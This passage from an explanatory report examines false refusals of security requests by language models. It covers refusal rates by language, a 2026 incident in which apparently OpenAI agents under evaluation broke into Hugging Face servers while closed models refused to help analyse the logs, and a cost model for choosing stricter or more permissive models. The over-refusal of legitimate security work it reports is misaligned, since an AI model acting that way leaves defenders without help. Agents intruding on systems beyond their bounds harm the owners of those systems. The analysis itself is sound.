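| Qwen1.5 7B | Hindi | 33.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Bengali | 30.4% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Malayalam | 26.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Odia | 24.0% |
| Llama 4 (larger) | Telugu | 23.2% |

Mistral's refusal rate for harmless prompts in Punjabi is high even for that model. In the nine languages where its rate was not among the study's ten highest, it refused at most 21.6% of them. Qwen refused harmless prompts most often in Hindi, the most widely spoken of the 12 languages, so a shortage of training text can't fully explain these refusals.

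Despite these refusals, GPT-4o labelled 45.5% of Mistral's answers and 49.5% of Qwen's as unsafe over the full set of prompts. Those figures overstate the danger, because GPT-4o's instructions counted factual errors as unsafe, and small models make many errors in languages they have barely learned. GPT-4o's labels also agreed only moderately with human labels in Punjabi (a kappa of 0.60).

Some of the refusals may have occurred because the model didn't understand the prompt, as perhaps happened when Aya refused harmless Somali prompts. Either way, a Punjabi-speaking administrator could hardly use this version of Mistral for security work. Both small models are more than two years old, and newer ones may well do better. Nobody seems to have measured false refusals of security requests in these languages.

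### What Hugging Face did when closed models refused

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an AI system had broken into some of its servers. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

The staff first sent the material to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked it because it was full of real attack commands and malicious code. CBS News identifies Claude Opus and Fable as models whose safeguards hindered the work. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen passwords and other secrets in the log never left the company.

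Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that anyone who plans to rely on a commercial model should try it on real malicious material first. Both recommendations are sound, and the second takes almost no effort.

GLM-5.2 is far too large for a laptop, with 753 billion parameters according to the software developer Simon Willison. But Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a mid-sized model, scored only one point lower on an index of general ability. A smaller company might therefore manage a similar investigation with a mid-sized model. The index doesn't measure forensic work or refusals, so the company would have to test the model on both.

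Attackers can also benefit from the permissiveness that helped Hugging Face. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help agents develop exploits, and rated its abilities in this field as similar to Claude Opus 4.6's. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

### Choosing a stricter or a more permissive model

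The main argument for stricter refusal is that a model that declines to write ransomware will stop some people who would ask once and give up, without affecting anyone who never asks about security. Refusal training is also one of the few safeguards available to open-weight developers, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out. An honest user who is refused can often reword the request or use another tool.

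The argument for fewer refusals is that determined attackers can download a copy altered to refuse less, so refusals mostly affect people who follow the rules. Students need to see how attacks work, and defenders need quick answers during an attack. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The companies opposed a ban on open-weight models but took no position on how often such models should refuse, so their letter only partly supports this argument.

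Campbell and colleagues go too far in saying that refusals burden defenders while attackers face no constraint. Defenders can download permissive models too, as Hugging Face did, and many would-be attackers won't make the effort to find one. The disagreement depends largely on how many people would misuse a model that answered at once but wouldn't look for an altered copy if it refused. No study cited here measures that.

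An operator can still work out roughly what would justify a stricter model. Let *q* be the share of requests that are malicious, *r* the extra share of those that the stricter model refuses, and *f* the extra share of legitimate requests that it refuses. If *M* is the harm from answering a malicious request and *B* the cost of refusing a legitimate one, the stricter model is better when

*q* × *r* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *B*

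Suppose the stricter model refuses 30 percentage points more of the malicious requests and 10 points more of the legitimate ones. On a public service where one security request in 100 is malicious, the stricter model is worth using if answering a malicious request does at least 33 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. For a company's own security team, with perhaps one malicious request in 10,000, that ratio would have to be more than 3,000. These thresholds assume that refusing a malicious request prevents all the harm that answering it would do. If four in five of the people refused malicious help would get the same help elsewhere, the first threshold rises from 33 to about 165.

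These numbers are invented, but an operator can estimate most of them, and the evidence to look for depends on who uses the model.

| Deployment | Evidence for a stricter model | Evidence for a more permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot or coding assistant | Logs show plain requests for malware, and few users try again after a refusal | Most of the refused requests prove to be legitimate |
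| Security team's private copy | Outsiders can reach the model, or it can run commands on live systems | The model refuses many of the team's past requests, and only vetted staff can use it |
| Security course | The extra refusals are nearly all of requests for working malware | The model refuses explanations that the course requires |

A firm can also run two models, a stricter one for customers and a more permissive one for its security staff. Access then depends on who the user is, which the firm can check, rather than on what the user claims in a prompt. Linder and colleagues propose a policy based on technical content, which also avoids relying on such claims.

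Published false refusal rates are a weak basis for choosing a model, because they come mostly from larger models and from other people's requests. A security team can instead run 200 of its own past requests through each candidate model and count the refusals. If a model refused 24 of them, its false refusal rate would be 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 17%. A sample of this size is enough to rule out a model that refuses a third of the team's work. The test should include any guard model the team plans to use. A team that works in several languages needs a separate sample for each.
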